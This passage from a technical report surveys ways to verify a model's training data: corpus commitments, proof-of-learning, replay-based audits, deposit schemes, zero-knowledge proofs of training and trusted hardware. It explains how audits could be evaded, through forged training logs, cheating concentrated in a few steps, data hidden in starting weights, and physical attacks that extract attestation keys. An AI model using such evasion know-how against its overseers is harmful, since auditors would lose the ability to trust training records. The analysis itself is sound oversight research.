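The corpus on a developer's disks can differ from what the model processed. Developers often repeat data they consider valuable. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports using a web dataset of 427.9 billion tokens of code three times, for a total of 1.28 trillion tokens, and a smaller set of instruction examples six times. A developer may also stop training before reaching some documents, so a search of the stored corpus could find a page the model never processed.

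The developer can fix this by logging each document sampled during training and the step at which it appeared. At 16 bytes per entry, the log for a run that uses 10 billion documents three times each would take up 480 GB. The developer can then commit to the log as well.

If a fixed program and random seed determine the order of the training data, the developer can store those and regenerate the list later. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* reports that every Pythia model saw the same 300 billion tokens in the same order, which shows that a data order can be fixed in advance. If engineers skip a faulty batch or change the data mixture during training, the log has to include those changes too, because the program and seed won't reproduce them.

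### Comparison with the cost of training

Suppose a developer rents a 128-core machine for $10 an hour, pays $20 per terabyte per month for storage, and keeps everything for ten years. Including the possible extra time for the VRF, the cost would be about:

- $150,000 for a tree of whole documents
- $270,000 for a tree of 2 in 41 windows
- $2.8 million for a tree of every window

Both prices are assumptions. In the first case, storing the text accounts for nearly all of the cost, and hashing it and building the tree cost less than $400. The totals leave out staff, and an engineer's salary would probably cost more than the computing.

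Frontier training costs far more. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs of the models it released. *The price of the frontier* (Poleg) puts the most expensive single run, as of July 2026, in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Even the tree of every window would add about 0.6 percent to the cost of a $500 million run.

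Trees cost more relative to training when a model is cheaper to train but its corpus is just as large. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens and uses 49 billion of its parameters for each one. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, training took about 10²⁵ operations, about a fiftieth of the research institute Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, the largest run it knows of. Denain and Wu convert operations into dollars by assuming that chips run at 15 to 35 percent of their peak speed and cost $1.50 to $3 an hour. On those assumptions, training cost between $12 million and $55 million. A tree of every window would cost about $6 million over ten years, or 11 to 50 percent of the training cost. A tree of whole documents would cost about $320,000, or at most 3 percent.

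## Checking the link to the model by replaying parts of training

An exclusion proof shows only that the virology protocol is absent from the committed corpus. The proof would be the same even if the developer had trained on different data, so linking the corpus to the model requires evidence from the training run.

A run can supply that evidence because it consists of many small steps that someone else can repeat. In each step, a program takes a batch of data, calculates how changing each weight would affect the model's error on that batch (the gradient), and adjusts the weights slightly. In its simplest form, a step is

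W(t+1) = W(t) − η · g(W(t), B(t)),

where W(t) stands for the weights at step t, B(t) for the batch, g for the gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustment. If the developer has saved the weights before and after a step, an auditor can repeat the calculation with the declared batch and compare the results. Undeclared text in the original batch would have changed the gradient, so the replay would end at different weights.

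Replaying every step costs as much as training the model again, so most schemes replay only a selection.

### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed replaying parts of training to settle who owns a model. During training, the owner can log the weights at regular intervals, along with the data points in each batch and the training settings. A thief who copies the finished weights does not have this record. A verifier re-runs some of the intervals and accepts each one if the resulting weights are close enough to the logged ones.

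The verifier has to allow some difference because computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change a sum. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor (GPU), the usual chip for training, splits a long sum into thousands of parts and combines them in an order that depends on its design. Two kinds of GPU therefore get slightly different gradients from the same batch, and the differences carry over into later steps. As *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out, several sets of weights can fall within the same tolerance.

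To reduce computation, Jia and colleagues had the verifier check only the largest weight changes in each pass through the data. They reasoned that a forger would need large changes to reach the stolen weights.

Other researchers soon broke the scheme. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) described a fake log whose entries are so close together that a negligible change from one to the next passes the check. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that this worked only with a lenient verifier, such as one that let the weights differ by 10 percent after 100 steps. They also presented attacks that needed less computation and worked under every configuration. These exploited the tolerance and the predictable choice of steps to check, which let a forger steer the verifier towards parts of the log that would pass. Fang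 and colleagues concluded that a provably secure version would require a better theory of how training behaves, and suggested commitments, including one to the dataset, as a promising direction.

Proof-of-learning also assumes that the cheat is a model thief, who wants to spend less than the original training cost. That assumption doesn't suit an audit of training data, because a developer hiding the virology protocol has already paid for the training, has the true log and may be willing to spend more to falsify it. Shavit therefore set a stricter goal, that the auditor should accept only the original transcript even if the developer would pay double the cost of the run to produce a false one. Forgery is a real risk, since *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes forged logs that replace some data points with others while keeping the weight changes almost identical.

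### Proof of training data

Choi and colleagues tried to meet this stricter goal in 2023. In their protocol, the developer gives the auditor the whole training transcript and the code.

The protocol ties the run to the declared corpus through the random seed, the number from which a program generates all its random choices. The developer hashes every item d and computes

s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r),

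where r is a 32-bit number that the developer can vary to run several experiments. The seed s determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. If the developer later deletes the protocol from the declared corpus, the seed changes completely. The saved weights then no longer fit the starting point or the order that the auditor calculates. The seed also makes it hard to design data that pushes the weights in a chosen direction, because the developer would need to know the weights at the moment the model processes that data, and any change to the data changes them.

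But the seed depends only on what the developer declares. A developer could declare a clean corpus, compute the right seed, then add the virology protocol to one of the batches and still pass this check.

A second test looks for signs that the model really trained on the declared data. Choi and colleagues found that language models briefly overfit to whatever they have just processed. For an item d and weights W, they define a memorisation score

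M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d,

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. The score jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the item and then gradually fades.

To check an interval, the auditor samples 1 percent of its items and counts how many have a larger jump than the median training item. If the declared order is false, about half will, and the chance that 70 or more out of 100 will is about 1 in 25,000.

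The jumps also give an upper bound on how much declared data the developer skipped. By definition, 10 percent of held-out items have jumps in the lowest tenth of held-out jumps, and skipped items should behave the same way. If the developer skipped half the items in an interval, at least 5 percent of the interval's items should therefore have jumps that low. If only 1 percent do, the developer skipped at most about 10 percent of the items.

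The researchers trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text. The run had 18,000 steps, and they saved the weights every 1,000. They then simulated several ways to cheat:

- **Joining two runs.** When they attached the end of one run to the beginning of another, the weights changed abruptly at the join, and later checkpoints showed no memory of the earlier data.
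- **Smoothing over the join.** Averaging the weights on either side made the change look gradual, but the averaged weights failed the memorisation test.
- **Skipping declared data.** The memorisation test gave a fairly tight upper limit for honest intervals, and flagged intervals where they had skipped even 5 percent.
- **Adding undeclared data.** The memorisation test found nothing, because an auditor cannot test items it does not know about.

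To catch added data, the auditor therefore has to re-run the interval in which it was added. Extra data makes the weights move further than usual, which can reveal that interval. If the developer skipped some declared data to compensate, the auditor has to pick the right interval by chance.

The new tests take about 1.3 percent as much compute as training. For each interval, the auditor computes four sets of losses, each covering 1 percent of the data, and computing a loss takes about a third as much compute as training on the same text (4 × 1% ÷ 3 ≈ 1.3%). With 18 intervals, re-running each one adds about 5.6 percent of the training compute.

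Choi and colleagues' verification protocol still misses small additions to the training data, so it cannot yet detect copyright violations. A virology protocol of 1,500 tokens would make up about three millionths of the data in one interval, or about 1/16,000 of the smallest addition they simulated. Numerical noise would probably hide its effect on the weights, even if the auditor happened to re-run the right interval.

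The protocol also requires giving the auditor all the developer's data and weights, and using hardware that can repeat parts of the run. It does not work for reinforcement learning, because the seed must be computed from the data before training, and reinforcement learning generates data during training.

### Training Witnesses

If the data is recorded at every training step, it doesn't have to be known in advance. Software that Liu and Sharma published in September 2026 adds each batch to a signed chain and records how the batch changed the model's weights and optimiser state. The optimiser state is mainly running averages of past gradients, which training programs use to decide how far to move each weight.

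For every step, the software:

1. records fingerprints of the current weights, the optimiser state and the batch;
2. lets the step run;
3. records fingerprints of the new weights and optimiser state;
4. hashes the chain so far to get a random number between 0 and 1;
5. replays the step if the number is 0.01 or lower, and compares the results.

The developer has to commit to the outcome of each step before learning whether the software will replay it, so the developer cannot cheat only in the steps that nobody will check, as a forger could with proof-of-learning. The fingerprints at the end of one step must also match those at the start of the next, so the developer cannot leave out a step or join two runs together.

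Hashing billions of weights at every step would be slow, so the software first multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, much narrower matrix and hashes the result to get a fingerprint. A change can leave the fingerprint the same only if it alters more numbers in a row of the weight matrix than the narrow matrix has columns, so a developer cannot hide a change to just a few weights. Liu and Sharma tried to train a model with 100 million parameters to behave differently while keeping the same fingerprint. The fingerprint detected all the altered models they report.

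To record the data, the software stores a secure hash of each batch and a simpler hash of every run of tokens of a fixed length. An auditor can use these hashes to check exactly whether a passage of at least that length is in the recorded data. The same record contains both the evidence about the corpus and the link to the model.

What an auditor can check depends on what the developer discloses. If the weights, data and training procedure are open, the auditor can check whether specific data was in the training set. If only the weights are open, the auditor can still check that a benchmark question was absent. Liu and Sharma guarantee neither check for a model available only through an online interface, so its auditor would need at least private access to the weights.

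The record is also less private than a zero-knowledge set. The researchers run a public leaderboard that compares the recorded data hashes with known collections of text and shows which ones match. A developer that wants to keep its sources secret could not publish its hashes this way.

With 1 percent of steps replayed, the software increased training time by at most 19 percent and memory use by at most 11 percent for a model with 2.02 billion parameters on two GPUs. A 19 percent slowdown would add about $95 million to the cost of a $500 million run. This is far more than the cost of committing to the corpus, even if the developer commits to every short passage.

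### Trusting a program on the developer's machine

The replays in Training Witnesses run on the developer's hardware, and the auditor sees only the signed record. The auditor therefore has to trust the program that runs the checks and signs the results.

Liu and Sharma obfuscate this program by scrambling its code so that the machine's owner cannot easily extract the signing keys or change how the program works. They assume that the developer cannot forge the program's behaviour, reuse its code elsewhere or modify it without spoiling the record. A zero-knowledge proof could replace this assumption, but would make training much slower.

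They do not claim that the obfuscation is completely secure. They tested it by asking an AI coding agent running the model Kimi K3 to produce a valid record for a model trained on undeclared data, but did not commission a full professional security audit. The agent failed after eight hours. This is weak evidence for a dispute over a valuable model, because a developer with something to hide could have a team of specialists work on the problem for months.

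The record also does not show what data the starting weights were trained on. Liu and Sharma allow any starting point so that the software can be used for fine-tuning. A developer could train on the virology protocol first and then begin the recorded run from the resulting weights. For a model supposedly trained from scratch, the auditor should check that the starting weights came from a random seed, as in the protocol by Choi and colleagues. For a fine-tuned model, the auditor needs a record of the earlier training too.

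Data could also enter through the training program, whose code could contain a copy of the protocol. To make this harder, the software measures the compiled program's size. That should stop a developer from hiding a whole corpus there, but a document of a few kilobytes would be much less noticeable.

### The odds of catching a single document

If the auditor replays each step with probability p, and k steps are dishonest, the chance of catching at least one of them is

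1 − (1 − p)^k.

Here (1 − p)^k is the chance that every dishonest step escapes detection. The formula holds if the developer cannot predict which steps will be replayed and if replaying a dishonest step always exposes it.

| Dishonest steps | 1% of steps replayed | 10% replayed | 50% replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
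| 300 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Random replay is therefore good at finding cheating that continues throughout a run. If a developer adds undeclared text to 300 steps out of a million, replaying a random 1 percent of the steps has a 95 percent chance of catching it. The chance would be the same for 300 altered steps in a longer or shorter run, as long as 1 percent of the steps were replayed.

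Replaying a small share of the training steps is unlikely to catch a document that appears only once. If the virology protocol is in a single batch, replaying 1 percent of the steps has a 1 percent chance of catching it. For a 95 percent chance, the auditor would have to replay 95 percent of the run.

A model usually retains little of a text it was trained on only once, so a developer that wants the model to learn the protocol would probably repeat it. Repetition helps the auditor only if the copies are in different training steps. A batch in the GPT-2 experiment held 491,520 tokens, enough for more than 300 copies of a 1,500-token document or nearly ten copies of the evaluator's whole benchmark. Packing many copies into one batch may teach the model less than spreading them out, but the developer can compromise. For example, it could train on the benchmark in ten separate steps and still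 have a 90 percent chance of escaping detection.

Liu and Sharma tested their software by adding, removing and replacing sequences evenly across the training run. The software detected these changes almost every time at the levels that earlier research had found effective for poisoning a model (corrupting its behaviour through its training data). These results match the formula, but they do not apply to a developer that concentrates its cheating in a few steps.

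They also argue that a dishonest developer could not repeat the run until no replay hit a dishonest step, because this would take about 100 attempts. That number is right for a run with about 460 dishonest steps, but if only one step is dishonest, the first attempt succeeds 99 times out of 100.

The mathematical guarantee is weaker than the table suggests. If a developer could design a change that left the weight fingerprint and the optimiser state intact, a replay would expose it only by comparing one randomly chosen weight. For a change to 1,000 weights out of 2 billion, the guaranteed chance of detection would be about 1 in 200 million. Ordinary training on an extra document changes far more than 1,000 weights and also changes the optimiser state, so a 1 percent chance of detection per step is more realistic.

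### Making every replay exact

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) instead let many auditors share the work of replaying the entire run. They also removed the numerical noise, so a replay on any supported machine gives exactly the same bits as the original.

Most training software already has a "deterministic" mode, but this only makes one machine repeat its own results. To make different machines agree, Donaghy and colleagues wrote a library that settles each source of disagreement:

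- It adds numbers in a fixed order on every chip.
- It always rounds after a multiplication and again after the following addition. Some chips would otherwise combine the two and round only once.
- It treats extremely small numbers as zero, because some chips do this by default and others do not.
- It calculates each random number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence, so the result does not depend on how many processors share the work.

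The order of the data also doesn't depend on the number of GPUs, so an auditor with one machine can replay the whole cluster's work piece by piece.

The team used this library to train OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens. The run took 80,957 steps and nearly 28 days on 48 GPUs. The team released the data, the code, a hash for each step and the weights from every hundredth step. Anyone can replay a step, even on an Apple computer, and compare the resulting hash with the released one. If the original batch contained even one undeclared document, the hashes would almost certainly differ, no matter how little the document changed the weights.

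This solves the problem of small effects but not of coverage. If volunteers replay 90 percent of the steps, chosen at random, a single dishonest step still has a 10 percent chance of not being checked. Replaying every step is realistic for a model of this size. A typical step took 28 seconds on 48 GPUs, so one GPU of the same kind would need about 22 minutes. The whole run would take roughly 32,000 GPU-hours, which 1,000 auditors with one GPU each could complete in 32 hours.

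However, exact arithmetic made training about five times slower than with ordinary optimised software on the full cluster, and nearly seven times slower on a single machine with eight GPUs. Partly for this reason, the team used a tenth as many training tokens as the comparable open model OLMo 2 1B, and OPEN-1B scores lower on benchmarks, averaging 25.4 against 31.9. A fivefold increase in computing would add about $2 billion to the cost of a $500 million run. No developer is likely to accept that, although better software could reduce the difference.

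Larger models would also need more storage. At 10 bytes per parameter for the weights and optimiser state, each OPEN-1B checkpoint takes up about 16 GB, and saving one every 100 steps produces about 13 TB. For a model with a trillion parameters, each checkpoint would be 10 TB. A million-step run saved at the same interval would produce 100,000 TB, which would cost about $24 million a year to store at $20 per terabyte per month. Saving checkpoints less often would reduce the storage needed, but an auditor would have to replay more steps to reach the step in question.

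The shared audit also depends on the developer publishing the corpus. A developer that keeps its data secret would have to find inspectors it trusts with all the data, so far fewer inspectors could share the work.

### Deposits and penalties

A small chance of detection can still deter a developer if the penalty is large enough. Optimistic schemes therefore accept a training run by default, check a random part of it, and impose a penalty if the check fails.

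*OVIG* (Su, Yao et al., 2026) describes such a scheme for companies that pay an outside provider to fine-tune a model. The company specifies the data and settings, and the provider puts down a deposit. After training, the provider publishes a Merkle root of the weights it saved at regular intervals. A committee then replays some of the intervals, which are chosen by public randomness only after the root is published. If the committee accepts all of them by majority vote, the provider is paid and gets its deposit back. Otherwise it loses the payment and some or all of the deposit.

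The committee can use different GPUs from the provider, so it needs a tolerance for numerical noise. Su and colleagues set this tolerance by measuring how much gradients differed between honest runs on ten kinds of GPU, then tripling the resulting limits. They compare the whole distribution of differences because a single overall distance can hide a large deviation in a few places.

They tested the scheme against an attack that changes a model's answers to selected questions by as much as the verifier will tolerate. With replay intervals of 2,000 steps on the language model Qwen3-4B, every attack succeeded when the verifier compared only the overall distance between weights, as in proof-of-learning, and none succeeded when it used the new limits. In a separate comparison, 86 percent of attacks succeeded against a verifier that used only a version of the memorisation test. That result is little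 evidence about the full protocol by Choi and colleagues, which also re-runs intervals.

The scheme could also detect small changes to the data. When the provider altered one token in the input to Qwen3-4B, the gradients in a single-step replay typically differed by about 700 times the permitted amount. This is encouraging for fine-tuning, where batches are small. In pre-training, one document may be among thousands in a batch, so its effect on the gradient would be much smaller.

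Replaying 5 percent of the intervals with a committee of five increased computation by 14.3 percent. Saving once every 2,000 steps instead of at every step reduced storage for a million-step run from about 100 TB to 50 GB. But these figures are for training only 25 million of the model's 4 billion parameters, so full training would need far more storage.

Honest providers sometimes fail the check by accident. In most of the tests, this happened in less than 0.5 percent of intervals, but the rate reached 1.1 percent when the researchers reused limits from one dataset on another. The deposit has to take this into account. If p is the chance of catching a dishonest provider and f the chance of wrongly rejecting an honest one, the penalty L has to satisfy

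L > (savings + (1 − p) · V) / (p − f) − R,

where R is the payment for the work, V is what the provider gains from successful cheating, and "savings" means the training costs it avoids.

The same reasoning applies to a developer that wants to hide the virology protocol. If hiding it is worth $10 million and the savings and payment are zero, the penalty would need to be about $211 million when the chance of detection is 5 percent and the chance of false rejection is 0.5 percent. If the chance of detection is only 1 percent, the penalty would need to be almost $2 billion. A regulator could in principle use fines instead of deposits, but a court may hesitate to impose such a large fine if numerical noise could have caused the failed check.

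The scheme by Su and colleagues also assumes that most of the committee is honest, and it does not keep the data private during an audit. It suits a company that wants to check a provider's work and is willing to share the data with the committee. A developer with a secret corpus would have to reveal the data in every interval the committee selects.

If two parties have both run the training and got different final hashes, exact replay lets a referee settle the dispute without repeating the whole run. The parties compare their hashes from halfway through, then from halfway through the part where the disagreement began, and so on. For OPEN-1B's 80,957 steps, at most 17 comparisons would find the first step on which they disagree, and the referee would need to replay only that step. The challenger still needs the full corpus and enough hardware to repeat the entire run. Choi and colleagues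 suggest a similar approach for an auditor with limited hardware. The auditor could ask the developer to repeat a suspicious interval and save the weights more often, until the remaining part is short enough to check.

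## Checking the link with zero-knowledge proofs, secure hardware or a trusted inspector

Replaying a training run usually requires giving the corpus and the weights to someone outside the company. A developer that won't share them can instead prove mathematically that it trained the model as declared, train on chips that sign a record of what they ran, or let in an inspector whom both sides trust and who tells everyone else only the result.

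### What a proof of training establishes

In *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, Garg, Goel and colleagues (2023) defined what such a proof has to show. The developer publishes commitments to its data and to the finished weights, along with the training algorithm and its settings, such as the batch size and the number of steps. It then proves that running this algorithm on the committed data gives the committed weights. The auditor sees neither the data nor the weights.

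If the developer uses the same data commitment for exclusion proofs, the auditor can conclude that the virology protocol is absent from the committed corpus and that this corpus produced the model. Because the proof covers every training step, the developer could not produce a valid one if even one batch contained an undeclared document. Replaying a sample of the steps would probably miss that document.

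However, the two kinds of proof need different commitments. A zero-knowledge set is a tree of hashes, while most proofs of training commit to tables of numbers in an algebraic form. The developer must therefore also prove that the tree and the tables contain the same text. Sharma's protocol for the bank and the financial technology company lacks this step.

### Why proofs of training are slow

Proof systems use finite-field arithmetic, which works with whole numbers modulo a large prime. Training uses fractions, and converting them takes a lot of extra computation. For example, a developer could count in thousandths, writing 0.25 as 250 and 0.5 as 500. Their product is 125,000 millionths, which the developer has to scale back to 125 thousandths before the next multiplication. Processors round numbers automatically, but a finite field has no rounding operation, so the developer has to prove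 that it scaled each product correctly. In the test by Garg and colleagues, ordinary training took about 1 second, while the same training in a 128-bit field took 11.5 seconds, not counting any work on the proof.

Proof systems save time by checking results without repeating the whole calculation. Suppose the developer multiplies two matrices (tables of numbers) and reports the result C:

- A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4).
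- B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).
- C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

The auditor picks a random pair of numbers, say (1, 2). Multiplying B by this pair gives (17, 23), and multiplying A by the result gives (63, 143). Multiplying C by the original pair also gives (63, 143), so C passes. If the developer had written 51 instead of 50 in C, the last number would have been 145 and C would have failed. This check, called Freivalds' algorithm, takes a tiny fraction of the work of multiplying A by B when the matrices have thousands of rows. Most proofs for large models use a related method, the sumcheck protocol, which reduces a claim about a huge sum to a check at one random point.

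These shortcuts do not work for functions such as exponentials. In *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the developer instead proves that each input and its output appear together in a public table of correct pairs.

The developer also has to account for every intermediate value in training, and a pre-training run can have a million steps. In each step, every matrix multiplication in the forward pass, where the model makes its predictions, leads to two more in the backward pass, which calculates the gradient. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that proving one fine-tuning step for a model with 7 billion parameters used about 2.9 TB of GPU memory in total. The computation fitted on an 80 GB chip only because the software handled one layer at a time.

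### From logistic regression to language models

Garg and colleagues tested their protocol on logistic regression, using a dataset of 262,144 records with 1,024 features each, about 4 GB. The developer's side took 518 seconds to prove that the training was done correctly and another 3,690 seconds to prove that the data was in the right form. The total was 70 minutes for 1 second of training, not counting an untimed preparatory phase. Checking the proof took less than half a minute.

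Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) extended proofs of training to neural networks with Kaizen, a system described in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*. They tested it on a 10-million-parameter version of VGG-11, an image-recognition network. After each training step, Kaizen produces a proof that covers that step and all the earlier ones, so the size of the final proof doesn't depend on the number of steps. The proof is 1.36 MB, and an auditor can check it in about a tenth of a second.

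Producing the proofs is much slower. An early version of the paper gives 22 minutes per step of 16 images, and *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a later figure of about 15 minutes. At 15 minutes a step, one pass through a million images would take about 21 months.

Liao and colleagues extended the proofs to language models by covering only low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Their system, now called VeriLoRA, proves that the forward pass, backward pass and weight update were computed correctly. According to Xia and colleagues, proving one step took 122 to 249 seconds on one GPU for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At 249 seconds per step, proving a fine-tuning run of 10,000 steps would take about 29 days on one GPU.

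The system in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* is faster, at 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step on two to four GPUs, and can combine the proofs for all the steps into one certificate. Xia and colleagues note that the paper does not report the model's size. They also warn against comparing such figures directly, because the systems differ in hardware, input length and level of security.

At this speed, a company could afford to generate a proof for a short fine-tuning run. But a proof of LoRA training doesn't show what data the frozen weights were trained on. A 1,000-fold overhead would raise the cost of a $500 million pre-training run to $500 billion.

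### Proving something about the result

If the developer could prove that the final weights fit the data, without proving how it found them, the computation needed for the proof would no longer depend on the number of training steps. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) presents a proof of this kind, which bounds the distance between the trained model and the best possible model for the committed data.

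A very small model shows how this can work. Suppose the data is 2, 4 and 9, and the model is a single number w that should be as close as possible to all three, measured by

(w − 2)² + (w − 4)² + (w − 9)².

The slope of this function is 6w − 30, which is zero at the best value, w = 5. A developer that secretly added a data point of 25 would get w = 10 instead. On the declared data, the slope at w = 10 is 30. Dividing by 6 shows that w is 5 away from the best value, so the developer could not prove that its model was close to it.

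Tan and colleagues were also concerned that a dishonest developer could try many random seeds and keep one that biases the model. A proof that the developer followed the training algorithm would still be valid. A proof about the final weights does not depend on the seed.

The method works only for convex problems, where the error has a single lowest region, like the bottom of a bowl. That includes logistic regression but not language models, whose training can end at many different sets of weights that work about equally well. Small additions are also hard to detect. If the declared data had a million values with an average of 5, secretly adding one value of 25 would move the best value by only 0.00002, which might be within the permitted distance.

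In Liang and colleagues' method, the developer commits to the final weights, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. They measured 131 seconds for the main operations on 512 tokens with a 13-billion-parameter model. Although they call this a proof of training, it doesn't establish which data the developer used. An auditor could use the proof to get a trustworthy score for a membership inference test.

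### A design for frontier training

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose proving only a random sample of the calculations in a run. Their design has not been built. It would work as follows:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a joint commitment, H(H(specification), root of the dataset, root of the initial weights). The specification describes the model's architecture and one complete training step, including the seed for the order of the data, and stays private.
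2. The auditor picks random items from the committed dataset. The developer trains on them for one step and proves that it followed the specification.
3. During the run, the GPUs hash six intermediate results in each layer at every step and add the hashes to a public chain.
4. The auditor signs the latest link of the chain, so the developer can no longer change it, and only then reveals which steps and which numbers to check.
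5. The developer repeats those calculations on its own GPUs and produces a proof that the numbers match the published hashes and that the arithmetic is correct.

The auditor never receives the numbers themselves. The developer can merge the proofs into a single proof of about 200 KB, which would reveal only the model's approximate size and number of layers.

The proofs would also check the floating-point arithmetic that the GPUs performed. Earlier systems convert the model to whole numbers first, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one that produced the weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues instead split each floating-point number into its sign, exponent and digits, which are all whole numbers, and use equations to check that the chip multiplied, added and rounded correctly. They estimate this takes about 90 equations for each multiplication and addition.

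Freivalds' algorithm does not work here because the two sides of its check add the same numbers in a different order, so rounding can make them differ even when the developer is honest. The auditor therefore checks randomly chosen entries of each matrix. With 4,605 entries, the chance of missing an error that affects at least 1 percent of a matrix's entries is at most 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 1 in 10²⁰.

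### What the 2–10 percent estimate covers

The design would add about 2 to 10 percent to the cost of a training run like that of Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Most of this comes from making the GPUs give exactly the same result each time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured that overhead on a 7-billion-parameter model, using eight GPUs. It was 1.6 percent for passages of 2,048 tokens, 3.9 percent for 4,096 and 8.2 percent for 8,192, so longer passages could push it above 10 percent. They estimated the other added costs rather than measuring them.

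This is far less than the fivefold slowdown in OPEN-1B, which had to give identical results on different kinds of chip. Here the developer repeats a step on the same kind of chip, and the proof has to reproduce that chip's rounding and order of addition. Each new kind of chip would need its own version of the proof.

The proofs themselves would add little to the cost. For a $100 million run of 100,000 steps, the suggested mix of 10,000 checks of single operations, 600 of one or more layers and 10 of complete steps would cost about $326,000. Checking one complete step would take 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000. Checking every step would therefore cost $1.4 billion, 14 times as much as the training, even though each check samples only some of the entries.

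Sampling reduces the work of checking but makes small additions hard to catch. If the developer trained on twice as much data as it declared, seven random checks of the input would expose it 99 percent of the time. But if the developer added a single virology protocol in one step, the roughly 10,600 suggested checks would miss it about 89 percent of the time, even if each check fell on a different step and exposed any cheating there.

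The developer could also promise before training that a public classifier would flag less than a stated share of the corpus as hazardous, and prove this from a random sample. If the classifier flagged none of 10,000 sampled documents, the auditor could be 95 percent confident that it would flag less than 0.03 percent of the whole corpus. A corpus of 10 billion documents could still contain almost 3 million that the classifier would flag.

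Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a deployable proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months, or around the middle of 2029, if researchers make progress on 13 open problems. The riskiest problem is proving a backward pass in native floating-point arithmetic, which nobody has done even for a model with a million parameters. Kaizen proves backward passes, but in a finite field. Another problem is that hardware faults would probably cause 100 to 1,000 errors in a run of this size, and a dishonest developer could try to pass off its own changes as faults.

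The design also leaves out much of current training, including reinforcement learning, runs spread over several data centres, and mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Its developers think it could feasibly be extended to all three. As with Training Witnesses, the auditor would also need evidence that the initial weights were random.

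### The 500,000-fold estimate

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives a much higher figure for the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs, roughly 500,000 times the ordinary computation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite this as the overhead for training, but Baker and colleagues calculated it for inference (running a finished model).

One estimate of how much zero-knowledge proofs slow inference is based on zkLLM, a system that took 803 seconds to prove one inference by a model with 13 billion parameters. Ordinary inference runs at 668 tokens per second on the same kind of chip. Assuming the 803 seconds covered one token, the proof takes about 536,000 times as long as ordinary inference (803 × 668).

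According to Xia and colleagues, however, the 803 seconds covered a prompt of 2,048 tokens, or about 0.39 seconds per token. The same comparison then gives an overhead of about 260-fold. This is probably too low, because 668 tokens per second is a speed for generating text, and models process prompts faster than that. At half of the chip's peak speed, processing 2,048 tokens should take about a third of a second, so a fairer estimate is around 2,000-fold. That is in line with VeriLoRA's 1,000-fold overhead.

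The remaining gap between 1,000-fold and 2–10 percent comes mostly from sampling. Kaizen and VeriLoRA prove all the calculations in a step, while the newer design proves only a few calculations in a few steps. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that full proofs of training now take little computation.

### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE) can sign an attestation, a statement of which program it ran, using a key stored in the hardware. For training data, the procedure could be:

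1. The auditor inspects the training program and records its hash.
2. Inside the TEE, the program decrypts each document, converts it to canonical form, adds its hash to the corpus tree and passes the same text on to training.
3. When training ends, the program outputs the root of the tree and a hash of the final weights.
4. The chip signs both, together with the hash of the program.
5. The auditor checks the signature using the manufacturer's certificate.

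The same program has to do both the hashing and the training. Otherwise, the developer could hash a clean corpus and train on a different one. The auditor also has to make sure that the program doesn't contain or generate hidden text, since the program could train the model on that text without hashing it into the tree.

Baker and colleagues describe such certificates and mention an open-source project that has built a limited version. A frontier training run uses thousands of chips, so each chip would also have to check that its neighbours were running the approved software. The chips could keep a secure count of the certificates they issued, so that a developer couldn't delete an awkward one unnoticed.

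A TEE is fast because the chip does the ordinary calculation. Rajore and colleagues measured a 1 percent slowdown when a model answered questions, but that figure may not hold for training, where thousands of chips constantly exchange data that they would have to encrypt. Baker and colleagues list the slowdown for a large training run as a question for hardware experts.

The main weakness of TEEs is physical security. Companies usually use them to protect a customer's data from the owner of a rented machine. In an audit, the developer may own the machine, have months alone with it, and want to forge the record. In 2025, academic teams published several attacks that exploit physical access, including Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. The teams put inexpensive electronics between a server's processor and its memory, and in some cases recovered the keys that sign attestations. A developer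 with such a key could sign a false statement about any corpus.

Software and design flaws are also a risk. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's security technologies of this type. Makers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after production, and replacing 4 million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Cameras and tamper-evident seals would make physical attacks harder, but the auditor would then rely partly on guards and inspections.

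### A trusted inspector

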